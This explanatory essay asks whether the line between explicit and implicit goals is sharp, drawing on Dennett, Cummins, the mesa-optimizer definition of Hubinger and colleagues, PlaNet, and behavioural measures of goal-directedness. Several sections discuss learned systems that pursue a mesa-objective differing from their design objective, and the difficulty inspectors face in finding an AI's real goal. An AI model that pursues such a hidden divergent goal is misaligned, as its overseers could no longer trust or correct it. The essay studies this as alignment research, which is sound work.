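# Explicit and implicit goals: whether the boundary is sharp, and how explicitness comes in degrees

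## What it means for a goal to be explicit or implicit

A goal is explicit when a system represents it and uses it as a goal in choosing what to do. It is implicit when the system's behaviour serves it although nothing in the system represents it as a goal. A driver who keeps a destination in mind and chooses roads to reach it has an explicit goal. A houseplant bends towards the window, which helps it catch light, but presumably nothing in the plant represents catching light as a goal. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers all use some version of this distinction, but they disagree about whether the boundary is sharp.

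The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) gives a much-discussed example in *Brainstorms*. The designer of a chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program represented other things explicitly, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from its other computations.

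Dennett was arguing against Jerry Fodor, whom he read as holding that to believe something is to have a sentence of an inner code in one's head. His other counterexample is the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, which everyone holds though hardly anyone has ever had the thought. So people seem to have beliefs that are not stored as sentences in their heads, and perhaps systems can have goals in the same way. But the parallel is imperfect. A person asked about zebras and overcoats comes up with the belief at once from other things she knows, and Dennett does not suggest that the chess program could have come up with anything about early queen moves.

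Two variants of Dennett's chess program help show whether it had the goal of getting its queen out. In the first, the programmer adds a small bonus to the score of any position where the queen has left its square before move ten. Unlike Dennett's program, this one contains something that concerns early queen moves, though it is only a number. The second keeps a list of current aims that includes "queen out by move ten", makes plans for each aim, and gives up an aim when someone deletes its entry. Most people would call the goal explicit in the program with the list and implicit in Dennett's, but the program with the bonus is harder to classify.

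### Basic terms

A *policy* is the rule, stored or learned, that takes a system from its situation to its action. A crude example is "when in check, move the king." An *objective function* scores outcomes or plans so that a system can compare them, as when a chess program counts nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, a reward function does this by assigning a number to each possible experience, as Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. *Search* means generating several candidate actions or plans and choosing among them by their scores, as when the chess program tries thirty moves on an internal board and plays the best one.

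A *representation* is something inside a system that stands for something else and that the system uses that way, like the sixty-four entries in a chess program's memory that record what is on each square. A system can represent a goal without having it. For example, a chess program's help file could contain the words "get the queen out" without affecting how the program plays. Abel and Ho stress that goals control behaviour, whereas a desire may never affect it.

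A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, as Dennett's program tends to bring out its queen. The program with the list of aims has dispositions too, so dispositions are not the opposite of explicit goals. Dennett points out that a computer program is itself "just a very complicated specification of a multi-track disposition", meaning a tendency that shows itself differently under different conditions. The two programs differ in the machinery that produces their dispositions.

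Explicit and implicit goals are often distinguished by whether an agent searches for a plan or follows a learned policy. The Alignment Forum's entry *Goal-Directedness* describes agents that represent a desired end state, compare it with the current one and plan a route, for instance with a shortest-path algorithm. It calls goal-directedness implicit when an agent has no such representation but its learned policy, which maps states directly to actions, still brings about the same end state. Representing a goal and searching for a plan do not always occur together. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) denies that a Kubernetes operator, software that manages applications on a cluster of computers, is an agent, because its policy is "fixed, not generated". But such an operator typically stores something very like a goal, a written description of the state the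 cluster should be in, and follows a fixed routine to bring the cluster closer to that state.

A neural network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes, using its weights, for one particular input. A goal might therefore be a lasting tendency in the weights, or appear temporarily in the activations after a user has asked for something. Neither set of numbers comes with labels, so researchers train *probes*, classifiers that read a piece of information from the activations, such as whether the queen is under attack. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers of this kind to try to detect goal-directedness itself, work that *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers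 can test this with *interventions*, in which they change the activations and see whether the chosen move changes too. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish networks that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one.

### What explicitness is not

Psychologists often call a memory or an attitude explicit when the person is aware of it. Explicitness in the sense used here doesn't require awareness. Dennett found many levels of explicit representation in the chess program, and nobody supposes that the program was aware of any of them.

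A goal can be explicit even if the system never states it. A dog that scratches at the door may represent being outside, though it can't say so. Conversely, a language model may print "my goal is to help you" because sentences like that were common in its training text, while something else determines what it does. How far a system can state the goal it acts on is a separate property, its *reportability*. "Explicit" can also mean "officially declared". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses it in this sense when it describes a goal that an academic field never "explicitly set" and that grew out of the field's history and practices.

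A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means. Either sort can be explicit. A chess program that puts "win the bishop" on its list of aims, purely for the sake of checkmate, has an explicit instrumental goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses "implicit goal" in a different sense, which has little to do with how a system stores its goals. In one experiment, an agent in a small maze had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key, and the key still influenced the agent's behaviour. They call the key an "implicit goal" because it looks like a goal but is worth nothing for the task.

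A system's own goal is most easily confused with the objective it was designed or selected for, which Richard Ngo calls its *design objective* in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Insects maintain complex societies through evolved instincts without understanding what those instincts are for. Dennett makes much the same point about nest-building in birds. He says natural selection explains why the behaviour suits its circumstances, just as it explains why the wings do, and the bird need not have the purpose in mind. Ngo thinks AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two networks that learned to play complex video games very well, probably also did so without understanding their design objective.

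The objective function is often written down in the training program, so it is easy to mistake it for a goal that is explicit in the network. The program uses it to score the network's play and adjust the weights, but the finished network may contain no copy of it. The network may also contain a different objective and search for options that score high on that one, in which case researchers call it a mesa-optimizer. Reading the training code doesn't show whether either is the case.

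### The possible answers

One view is that the line between implicit and explicit goals is sharp. On this view, a system either stores a goal and consults it or does not, and the program with the bonus looks hard to place only because nobody has examined it closely enough. The line could be sharp even if nobody can find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) describes the epistemicists, who hold that even "heap" has an exact boundary at some number of grains and that people cannot know where it lies. Epistemicists themselves grant that this is hard to believe.

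The line between explicit and implicit goals may instead be vague. In the examples from Varzi (2003), *Vagueness*, Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but our practices fix no exact number of hairs that separates bald men from the rest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates the difference between a sharp line and a vague one with two curves for "tall". A fixed threshold gives a step, while a threshold that varies around 180 centimetres gives a smooth slope with clear cases at both ends. If the line between explicit and implicit goals is vague, the program with the bonus is somewhere on the slope.

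A continuous scale goes further by replacing the yes-or-no question with "how much?", as one might give people's heights instead of calling them tall. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (2023), Joe Carlsmith discusses a related contrast, between brittle rules of thumb that happen to promote a goal and pursuit of the goal that adjusts to new circumstances. He calls this contrast "pretty clearly a spectrum rather than a binary" and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

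The scale for "heap" is the number of grains, but it is much less obvious what a scale for explicit goals would measure. The program with the bonus keeps its preference in one place, where a programmer can change it, but has no way to reason about it. Another system might reason well about an aim that no programmer could locate. If there are several scales, we can't say which system has the more explicit goal without saying in which respect. Words can be vague in this way too. Pelletier, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, cites William Alston's example of "religion", which depends on a number of criteria. An activity that meets all of them is a religion, one that meets none is not, and if it meets a middling number, the word neither applies nor fails to apply. Ngo treats agency similarly. He lists six traits, including planning and flexibility, each its own spectrum, and expects some AIs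 to score very high on some and very low on others.

The remaining answer is that there is no fact of the matter. The modest version covers only the middle cases, and most theories that locate vagueness in the meanings of words accept something like it. The sweeping version covers every case, including the program with the list. Observers attribute goals to a system because doing so helps them predict what it will do (Dennett calls this the intentional stance), and on the sweeping view there is no further fact about which goals the system really has.

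### Why a vague boundary is still a boundary

Explicit and implicit goals can differ even if nobody can say where the line between them is. Dennett's program could be turned into the program with the list through a series of tiny edits, none of which seems to make the goal explicit. Someone might conclude that the goal is no more explicit at the end than at the start, but the same reasoning would show that a million grains of wheat do not make a heap or, run in the other direction, that a single grain does. Most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument is defective, although they disagree about the defect. Noon is clearly different from midnight even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* observes, nobody can say exactly when the twilight between day and night begins.

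Stipulating a cut-off, such as that a goal is explicit if and only if it is stored in memory as a sentence, would change the subject. The encyclopedia's entry has a riddle that shows why. If you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? A speaker who answers by announcing that "decapitate" means "remove a head" is no longer talking about decapitation in the ordinary sense. New definitions are still acceptable if everyone can see that they are new. The entry suggests judging them by how simple they are, how much ordinary usage they preserve and how fruitful they are, which seems the right standard for definitions of explicit goals too.

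Some cases are borderline only relative to the tools at hand, while an absolute borderline case is one that no possible inquiry could settle. Detectives who could not choose between identical twins, for example, made progress once they learned that twins have different fingerprints. Much of the present uncertainty about neural networks may well be relative, because researchers can read so little of a large network's activity. The entry warns against giving up too soon, using the example of a snake's tail, which begins where the rib cage ends even though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable.

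### Why AI alignment researchers ask

The field of AI alignment tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and some of its plans for checking an AI assume that an inspector can find the AI's goal inside it. Behaviour alone is a weak guide to that goal. Ngo notes that one can describe practically any behaviour as maximising some utility function, and that a system can be trying to reach a goal while acting far from optimally, so he wants to look at the structure of the system's cognition. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* likewise describes both a behavioural account and one that focuses on how an agent represents and uses its goal.

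An AI's goals would be easiest to inspect if it had what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", separate from a "goal-pursuing engine" that contains its knowledge and skills, because reading the slot would show what the engine is working towards. He regards it as very much an open question whether trained networks are built like that or are closer to a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations set off. Ngo raises a similar doubt about defining an optimizer by the objective it explicitly represents, asking "what is explicitly represented within a human brain, if anything?" An inspector who searched Dennett's chess program for a goal about the queen would have found none, and so would have mispredicted how the program would play.

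## The view that a goal is explicit only when it is stored and consulted

Someone who can read a program's code can usually tell whether it stores a goal. Either one part of the program holds a description of what to aim for and another part reads it when choosing an action, or the program contains no such description. Those who think the boundary is sharp apply the same test to all systems, including brains and neural networks. On their view, a goal is explicit only if the system stores it and consults it, so if two programs play the same chess, it's possible that only one of them has an explicit goal.

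### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for whatever scores high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

The word "internally" makes this a claim about the algorithm a system runs, not the effects of its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm. Its designer did the searching, by considering various possible caps. Hubinger and colleagues call a system's design objective its purpose. Every AI system has a purpose, but it has a goal only if it optimizes for something itself.

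The search space can contain outputs, plans, policies or strategies. A chess program that always moves its king when in check, without considering other moves, isn't searching. An optimizer only has to look for options that score high, so it can miss the best one. It also has to contain the objective used to score the options, and it isn't enough that an observer could describe the system as if it had one. The definition doesn't specify what makes a representation explicit, and several objections to it start from that omission.

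Training a neural network counts as optimization in this sense, because the learning algorithm searches through possible weights for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the base optimizer. If it produces a network that also searches, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and they call the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. They imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for routes to doors, or for routes to red things. Someone watching it couldn't tell which until it reached a maze with blue doors and red objects that weren't doors.

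Training might also produce a network with no mesa-objective, only a collection of heuristics that happen to lead it to doors. An observer could still infer an objective from the network's behavior. Hubinger and colleagues call this its behavioral objective, but they note that even a bottle cap arguably has the behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger explained why he wanted a definition based on a system's internal structure. A network that searches and one that relies on heuristics may do equally well in training but behave very differently in new situations. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that training mostly selects networks for their behaviour. Hubinger agreed, but if two networks behave the same way in training, something else, such as a bias towards simpler algorithms, must determine which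 one training produces. He argued that one has to know what an optimizer looks like on the inside to estimate how likely training is to produce one. This is a good reason to define optimizers by their internal structure. But it doesn't establish that real networks divide neatly into those that meet the definition and those that don't, and Hubinger guessed that most networks of the time did not.

### A clear positive case

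The definition fits the agent PlaNet very well. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues built it to control simulated bodies from images alone, in tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup and making a cheetah run (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018). Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give PlaNet as an example of planning towards internally represented goals, which they define as consistently choosing behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes (*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022).

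From the images, PlaNet infers a compressed description of its situation, called a latent state. Two learned models work on these states. The transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the reward model predicts how much reward a state brings. To score a plan of *n* actions, PlaNet runs it through the transition model and adds up the predicted rewards:

score of the plan = r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(sₙ)

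Here s₁ to sₙ are the states that the transition model predicts will follow from the plan, and r(s) is the reward model's estimate of the reward in state s. The search starts with random plans. PlaNet scores them, keeps the best and generates new plans that resemble those. After several rounds, it averages the best plans and carries out the first action. It restarts the search when the next image arrives, so it evaluates thousands of action sequences for every step it takes.

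PlaNet has no policy network that could choose an action without this search. Hafner and colleagues found that its final performance was about as good as that of strong model-free agents, which learn a policy directly, and sometimes better. The model-free agents learn from the same rewards, but their trained policies can pick an action without predicting any reward. Someone watching two simulated cheetahs run, one controlled by each kind of agent, might not be able to tell which agent had a component for scoring possible futures.

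Ngo and colleagues consider an agent of this design whose reward model is systematically biased. Improving its transition model could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. In such an agent, errors about the world and a wrong goal are separate faults, which an engineer would repair in different components. This is probably the best evidence that the distinction between explicit and implicit goals can correspond to something real in a learned system.

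Even so, the reward model is a neural network, and Ngo and colleagues say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. The model might respond to the cheetah's speed, or to some feature of the images that usually goes with speed. Ngo and colleagues claim only that if the reward model learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those would count as goals. An inspector could therefore know where PlaNet keeps its goal without knowing what the goal is. They also want a concept that covers agents with no separate reward model, so they include implicitly learned representations that play an analogous role. Their concept therefore applies to more agents, but looking for a separate component is no longer enough to tell whether an agent has a goal.

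### Cummins's versions of the chess program

The philosopher Robert Cummins had already made a similar distinction in *Inexplicit Information* (1986), using Dennett's chess program. He asks what might have made the program bring its queen out early, and insists that we look at what the system represents while it is running, because the text of the program can mislead.

For example, the program might contain a rule to adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, when that piece is the queen, the running system will construct the goal "deploy the queen". This goal is explicit, but someone who searched the program's text for a rule about early queen moves would not find it. Cummins finds this case boring and assumes thereafter that the system never constructs such a goal.

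The tendency could also come from the order in which the program does things, in which case Cummins calls it *control-implicit*. His example is a program that diagnoses faulty circuits and always verifies the power supply before checking the capacitors. By the time it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be fine, so the program doesn't need to record that fact. A chess program might likewise consider its lowest-rated pieces first and get to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. Suppose its programmer was thinking mainly of the middle and end of the game and made the scoring favour aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive enough to score well, so the program keeps resorting to the queen much too early.

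The tendency may instead depend on the opponents. A chess program might use weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until the program can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is then really the opponent's goal. He compares this case to directions that lead to his house by counting turns, intersections and houses. The directions don't specify where he lives, and a reader could find out only by following them, on the ground or on a detailed map. He calls such information *domain-implicit*, because it is as much in the streets as in the directions.

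Finally, there might be an actual rule: if it is early in the game, deploy the queen. The system might hold this rule in memory, where it can look it up, or the rule might be one of the instructions in its program. Cummins thinks there is "all the difference in the world" between these. A system with the rule in memory knows what to do, a point he develops with novice and expert appliance repairers. A system that merely executes the rule is disposed to bring its queen out early. It represents the rule only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents "if pulled, then stretch".

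In support, Cummins contrasts the queen rule with an instruction in the same chess program to update the current position whenever the opponent has moved. Executing this instruction produces a representation of where the pieces are, which the program can use later, while executing the queen rule produces only a queen move. Cummins adds that a system knows or believes something only if it can use it as a premise in reasoning and can evaluate it against evidence. The record of the position meets the first condition, and also the second if the program can learn. The executed rule meets neither. The difference also matters in practice, because a system that is meant to alter its own rules must have them in memory.

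Cummins designed these tests for beliefs, and they need some adjustment for goals, because evidence can't show that a goal such as "get the queen out" is false. But evidence can show that the queen is already out, that she can't get out, or that getting her out would lose the game. A system that fully represents the goal as a goal should be able to take such evidence into account. The program with a list of current aims reasons from them when it plans, but this doesn't show that it could evaluate an aim and decide to drop it.

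Cummins may draw a sharp line, and so may Hubinger and colleagues, but the lines are in different places. They differ over the program that gives a small bonus to positions where the queen is out early. By the 2019 definition, the program is an optimizer if it tries out moves and scores them, and the bonus is part of its objective. Cummins's answer would presumably depend on how the programmer added the bonus. If the scoring routine contains an instruction to add it, the program executes that instruction without representing it, as with the queen rule.

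### Systems that serve goals without searching

The 2019 definition requires both a stored objective and a search, and some systems have only the objective. A thermostat stores a target temperature and compares the room with it, but it doesn't search through alternative actions. In *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski argues that their definition covers selection but not control, although people call both optimization. A selection process can try out any of its options and get feedback on how good each one is, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path and can't go back, so every adjustment affects the outcome.

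Demski lists some systems in rough order of how much they resemble agents, starting with bottle caps and then thermostats. He notes that a more complicated thermostat, with many sensors and many ways of correcting the temperature, might not store its target in any one place. He thinks plants are similar, because they achieve complicated things in complicated environments without any apparent stored target. Guided missiles can have a simple model of where the target is, but they probably steer by a formula, without comparing alternatives (he says he isn't sure about actual missiles). A chess program is a controller in the real game, because it can't take its moves back, but it chooses each move by selection. Demski thinks systems become "agent-like" somewhere before chess programs in this order.

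Anyone who wants a sharp line therefore has to decide whether storing and consulting a target is enough, or whether search is also necessary. If storing and consulting is enough, a thermostat has an explicit goal, and so does the Kubernetes operator with its written description of the cluster. That seems acceptable, provided nobody expects much of a thermostat's goal. If search is also necessary, a guided missile with a model of its target has no explicit goal, which is harder to believe. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty in a footnote. They worry about systems that optimize for something coherent but unsafe. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to do this, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo objects that the definition is too broad. It doesn't separate goal-directed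 planners such as humans from gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, which only improves the weights locally.

The amount of search can also vary. If PlaNet compared ten plans instead of thousands, and then only two, the reward model would still determine which of the two was chosen, so the definition would still apply, though the cheetah would probably flail. With a single plan, the reward model would make no difference. The line between one plan and two is sharp, but an agent that compares two random plans is much more like an agent with only one than like the original PlaNet. A sharp definition of search therefore leaves open how much the stored objective influences what the system does.

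Demski doubts that his distinction between selection and control is precise. He considers defining selection by perfect feedback on each option, but stochastic gradient descent gets imperfect feedback and still seems to be selection. He likes the idea that only the end result matters in selection while every outcome along the way matters in control, but by that test natural selection looks more like control. He wonders whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system, since a game-playing program is best seen as both. He grants that the label "selection process" describes much of what happens inside a system. Such a process has options, tries them and evaluates them, whereas all that matters about a controller is how effective it is.

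### The objection from human cognition

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate mesa-optimization. Evolution selects organisms for genetic fitness. Most organisms, such as plants, only implement heuristics that evolution selected, but human brains also run optimization algorithms with their own objectives, which may be why people sometimes decide not to have children. Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, objects that humans are clearly not mesa-optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues' own definition, because most of the optimizing humans do is implicit. He suggests that a person making a decision usually considers at most three or four alternatives, so the heuristics that generate those alternatives do most of the optimizing. He also sees little reason to think that the brain compares even these few against an explicit objective function. He treats a simple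 key-collecting network the same way, because it selects only by taking the largest of its final outputs.

If the definition excludes humans, it excludes our best example of a selection process producing something highly intelligent with goals of its own. People do sometimes search explicitly, however. Participants in the discussion of Barnett's post gave the examples of someone trying to get out of debt and the planning behind the September 11 attacks. Barnett conceded that a person who listed possible actions in a spreadsheet, wrote down their costs and chose the cheapest would certainly count, but his point was about more typical activities, such as walking around, looking for food and talking to people.

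Filan raised a similar question with Hubinger on AXRP, saying that he was almost on autopilot much of the time. For example, he jumped at loud noises, and he was asking questions just then because the interview was in his calendar. Hubinger replied that searching through the alternatives before every muscle movement would take far too much computation. He suggested that people might instead use heuristics most of the time and occasionally change them through careful search and planning. He thought it correct to call humans mesa-optimizers "of a form", but "relatively non-central" ones, and warned against relying too heavily on the comparison with evolution.

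The reply works if we apply the definition to particular decisions instead of whole people. A woman who compares three mortgages by their total cost is searching with an explicit objective, but she isn't when she jumps at a loud noise a minute later. The line could be sharp for each decision even though people do plenty of both in a day. Whether a system has explicit goals would then no longer be a yes-or-no question, because most people would have them only now and then.

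It also leaves open the question Ngo asked in 2020 of what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. The woman might start by comparing total cost, then begin to worry about the monthly payments, and finally choose the bank that was polite to her. She would have considered three options and preferred one, but it isn't obvious that her brain would have contained a function that scored them all. Hubinger says that he doesn't know what algorithm the brain runs, or what people's objectives are. He still maintains that humans have goals "in a mechanistic sense", because they look at different strategies and select among them. That is plausible, but he is inferring the mechanism from what people do and from what thinking feels like, which is awkward for a definition meant to avoid judging systems from the outside.

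### Whose representation it is

Filan also described a badly written program for navigating a maze. Its variable "my_utility" stands for finding the longest path, but its variable "my_maximizer" contains a function that minimises, so the program finds the shortest path when it applies one to the other. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of what "my_utility" specifies, and that a tool which revealed the names of variables but not what the functions did could badly mislead an inspector.

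In Cummins's terms, the program stores one part of its goal and executes another. The same is true of PlaNet, whose reward model gives each state a number, while the instruction to prefer high numbers is part of the planner. If someone reversed that instruction, the planner would use the same reward model to steer the cheetah away from the states it used to seek. Cummins observes that putting a rule in memory won't get it executed, because something has to pass control to it. So every explicit goal needs some executed instruction that makes it count as a goal, and an inspector who read only the stored part couldn't tell whether the system pursued or avoided what it described.

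Cummins also considers what happens when the chess program that executes the queen rule runs on a general-purpose computer. The rule may well be stored in a file on the disk, which an interpreter, the software that reads a program and carries out its instructions, consults throughout the game. The computer has then stored and consulted the rule, as the sharp view seems to require, but Cummins answers that the file is a database for the interpreter and not for the chess system. If engineers built the same program directly into a circuit, nothing would represent the rule any more, and the machine would play exactly as before.

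His answer seems right, but it means that we have to specify which system is supposed to represent a goal before we can say whether the goal is explicit. That is easy for the chess program, because engineers made the program and the interpreter separately. The choice is less clear for PlaNet. Numerical software reads the weights of the reward model from memory, much as the interpreter reads the queen rule, and passes the planner only scores. The planner can get a score for any state that the transition model predicts, which is more access than the chess system has to its executed rule. But the planner can't use the content of the goal as a premise, for instance to work out that running faster would help. In a network that nobody built from separate parts, a researcher would have to decide what counts as the planner before asking whether anything represents a goal to it.

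Barnett's own criterion depends on yet another reader, a researcher with tools. When someone in the discussion asked why an objective encoded in a neural network's connections shouldn't count as explicit, he replied that calling something explicit means "you could extract the information content easily". By that standard, a goal could become explicit when somebody invents a better probe, even though nothing in the network has changed.

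## The view that goals are attributed from behaviour

Some philosophers and AI researchers think a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having that goal, whether or not it stores the goal anywhere. On this view, Dennett's chess program had the goal of bringing its queen out early, because an opponent who expected it to do so would usually have been right. If they are right, the distinction between explicit and implicit goals doesn't separate systems that have goals from systems that lack them.

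### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *design stance*, an opponent works through the program's instructions and assumes the computer will follow them. From the *physical stance*, she traces the currents through its circuits, which would work in principle but take absurdly long. From the *intentional stance*, she assumes the computer has certain information about the board and certain goals, such as checkmate, and expects the most reasonable move given both. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict in practice from the first two stances.

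He thought it was beside the point whether the computer really has desires. An opponent who speaks of its "goal-specifications" instead will make the same predictions. She can also switch to the design stance to improve the program without contradicting herself.

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that any system the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To use the stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. In Dennett's 1971 example, a mouse sees a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, and anyone can predict that it will go towards the cheese without knowing anything about mouse brains. A system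 that can be predicted this way counts as a believer "whatever its innards", according to a summary of his view reprinted in PsychTable's *Intentional Stance*.

The stance may seem to apply to too many things. Dennett uses it on clams, thermostats and apple trees, and he describes some apple varieties as more cautious than others about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. If lightning has goals, saying that a chess computer has them too isn't very informative. In 1971 Dennett recommended the stance for systems that are probably well designed and that we can't practically predict from the other two stances, which would seem to exclude lightning.

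The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter test, which he calls the unity condition. One simple mechanism explains everything we might explain by saying that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees. But an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and it isn't credible that a single mechanism produces all of these behaviours and nothing else. Calling them food-seeking therefore tells us something that a physiologist's description would miss. By this test, a thermostat is a poor example of a system with a goal, even though anyone can read its stored target off the dial.

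Dennett doesn't think that goals depend only on the observer. He contrasts the view that whether someone has a belief is like whether she has a virus with the view that it is more like whether she has style. He accepts something from both. Belief is perfectly objective, but one can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing how well it works. Suppose a driver sets out for the airport and finds the main road closed. Someone who knows where she is going can still predict where she will end up, although her turns, speed and hand movements will all be different. This pattern exists whether or not anyone is watching her. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett describes such patterns as "absorbing physical perturbations".

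### The intentional stance in AI alignment

Hubinger and colleagues define a network's behavioral objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a system's behaviour what reward it seems to maximise. A follower of Dennett can reply that the behavioral objective is the only one we need. If a trained game-playing network acts as if it wanted a high score, we can predict it on that basis without asking whether it searches. On this version of the view, an AI's objective is whatever objective best predicts what it does.

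The obvious objection, that a mesa-objective will predict better in unfamiliar situations, may be wrong. A planner that relies on a learned model of the world may do something unrelated to its objective when the model is wrong, while a network without any search may keep scoring points in levels it has never seen. Still, someone who knows that the planner depends on a model knows what sort of failure to expect. Someone who knows only a behavioral objective doesn't, because they don't know why it has worked so far.

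Another difficulty, which Ngo raises in *AGI safety from first principles*, is that the stance works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We know roughly what mice want, but we have no comparable knowledge about a network with a trillion parameters. A commenter replied that goals have a special structure, such as being compressible, so there aren't that many to consider. The commenter was more worried that the stance provides no way to compute how goal-directed a system is.

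### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, provide one. They start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict it. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation, it is

MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

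Here π is the system's actual policy, and U is a utility function, which scores outcomes and expresses the goal we suspect the system has. D is a decision, Pa is what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and n is the number of options. The sum Σ runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

The remaining symbol, π\*, is a model of how an agent with the goal U would behave. Since an agent can pursue a goal badly, MacDermott and colleagues use many such models. For each possible level of success, they take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum selects the model that best predicts the system's behaviour. The first logarithm measures how likely each of the system's actual choices was under this model, and the second measures how likely it was under a blind guess.

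In their simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where it is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so that the mouse scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The most random policy with this average also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and it turns out to be the best model. With natural logarithms, the calculation is:

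- average for the model: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50
- average for a blind guess: log 0.5 ≈ −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random has a MEG of zero, as does one that always turns left, because it gets the cheese only half the time. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is not due to chance, but they mention that one could make its score negative instead.

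When they don't know the goal, they try a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. They tested the scores for known and unknown goals in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's policy more random, both scores fell. When they enlarged the goal region and used the best policy for each size, the score for the known goal also fell, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for an unknown goal stayed higher because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the region, which made it look as if it wanted those particular squares.

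MEG therefore comes in degrees, but these don't measure how explicit a goal is. The formula includes the mouse's policy but not how the mouse produces it. A mouse that pictures the cheese and plans a route gets the same score as one that turns towards the smell by reflex, provided they make the same choices equally often. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a network might reveal which variables its goals concern, and they hope eventually to apply MEG to a network's hidden states.

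The score also depends on which outcomes one chooses to measure. The mouse that always turns left scores zero when the outcome is cheese but 0.69 when it is turning left. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the outcome, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it prints. If an observer overlooks the outcome the system actually pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore regard MEG as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide.

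### Testing language models

An agent may also fail to reach its goal because it isn't capable enough, which says little about whether it was trying. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* mentions this as a weakness of behavioural measures in general. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for it. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

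GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, and the model could reach 18 with the skills it has. If it builds a tower of 16.5 centimetres, halfway between the two, its score is 0.5. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it builds the highest tower those skills allow.

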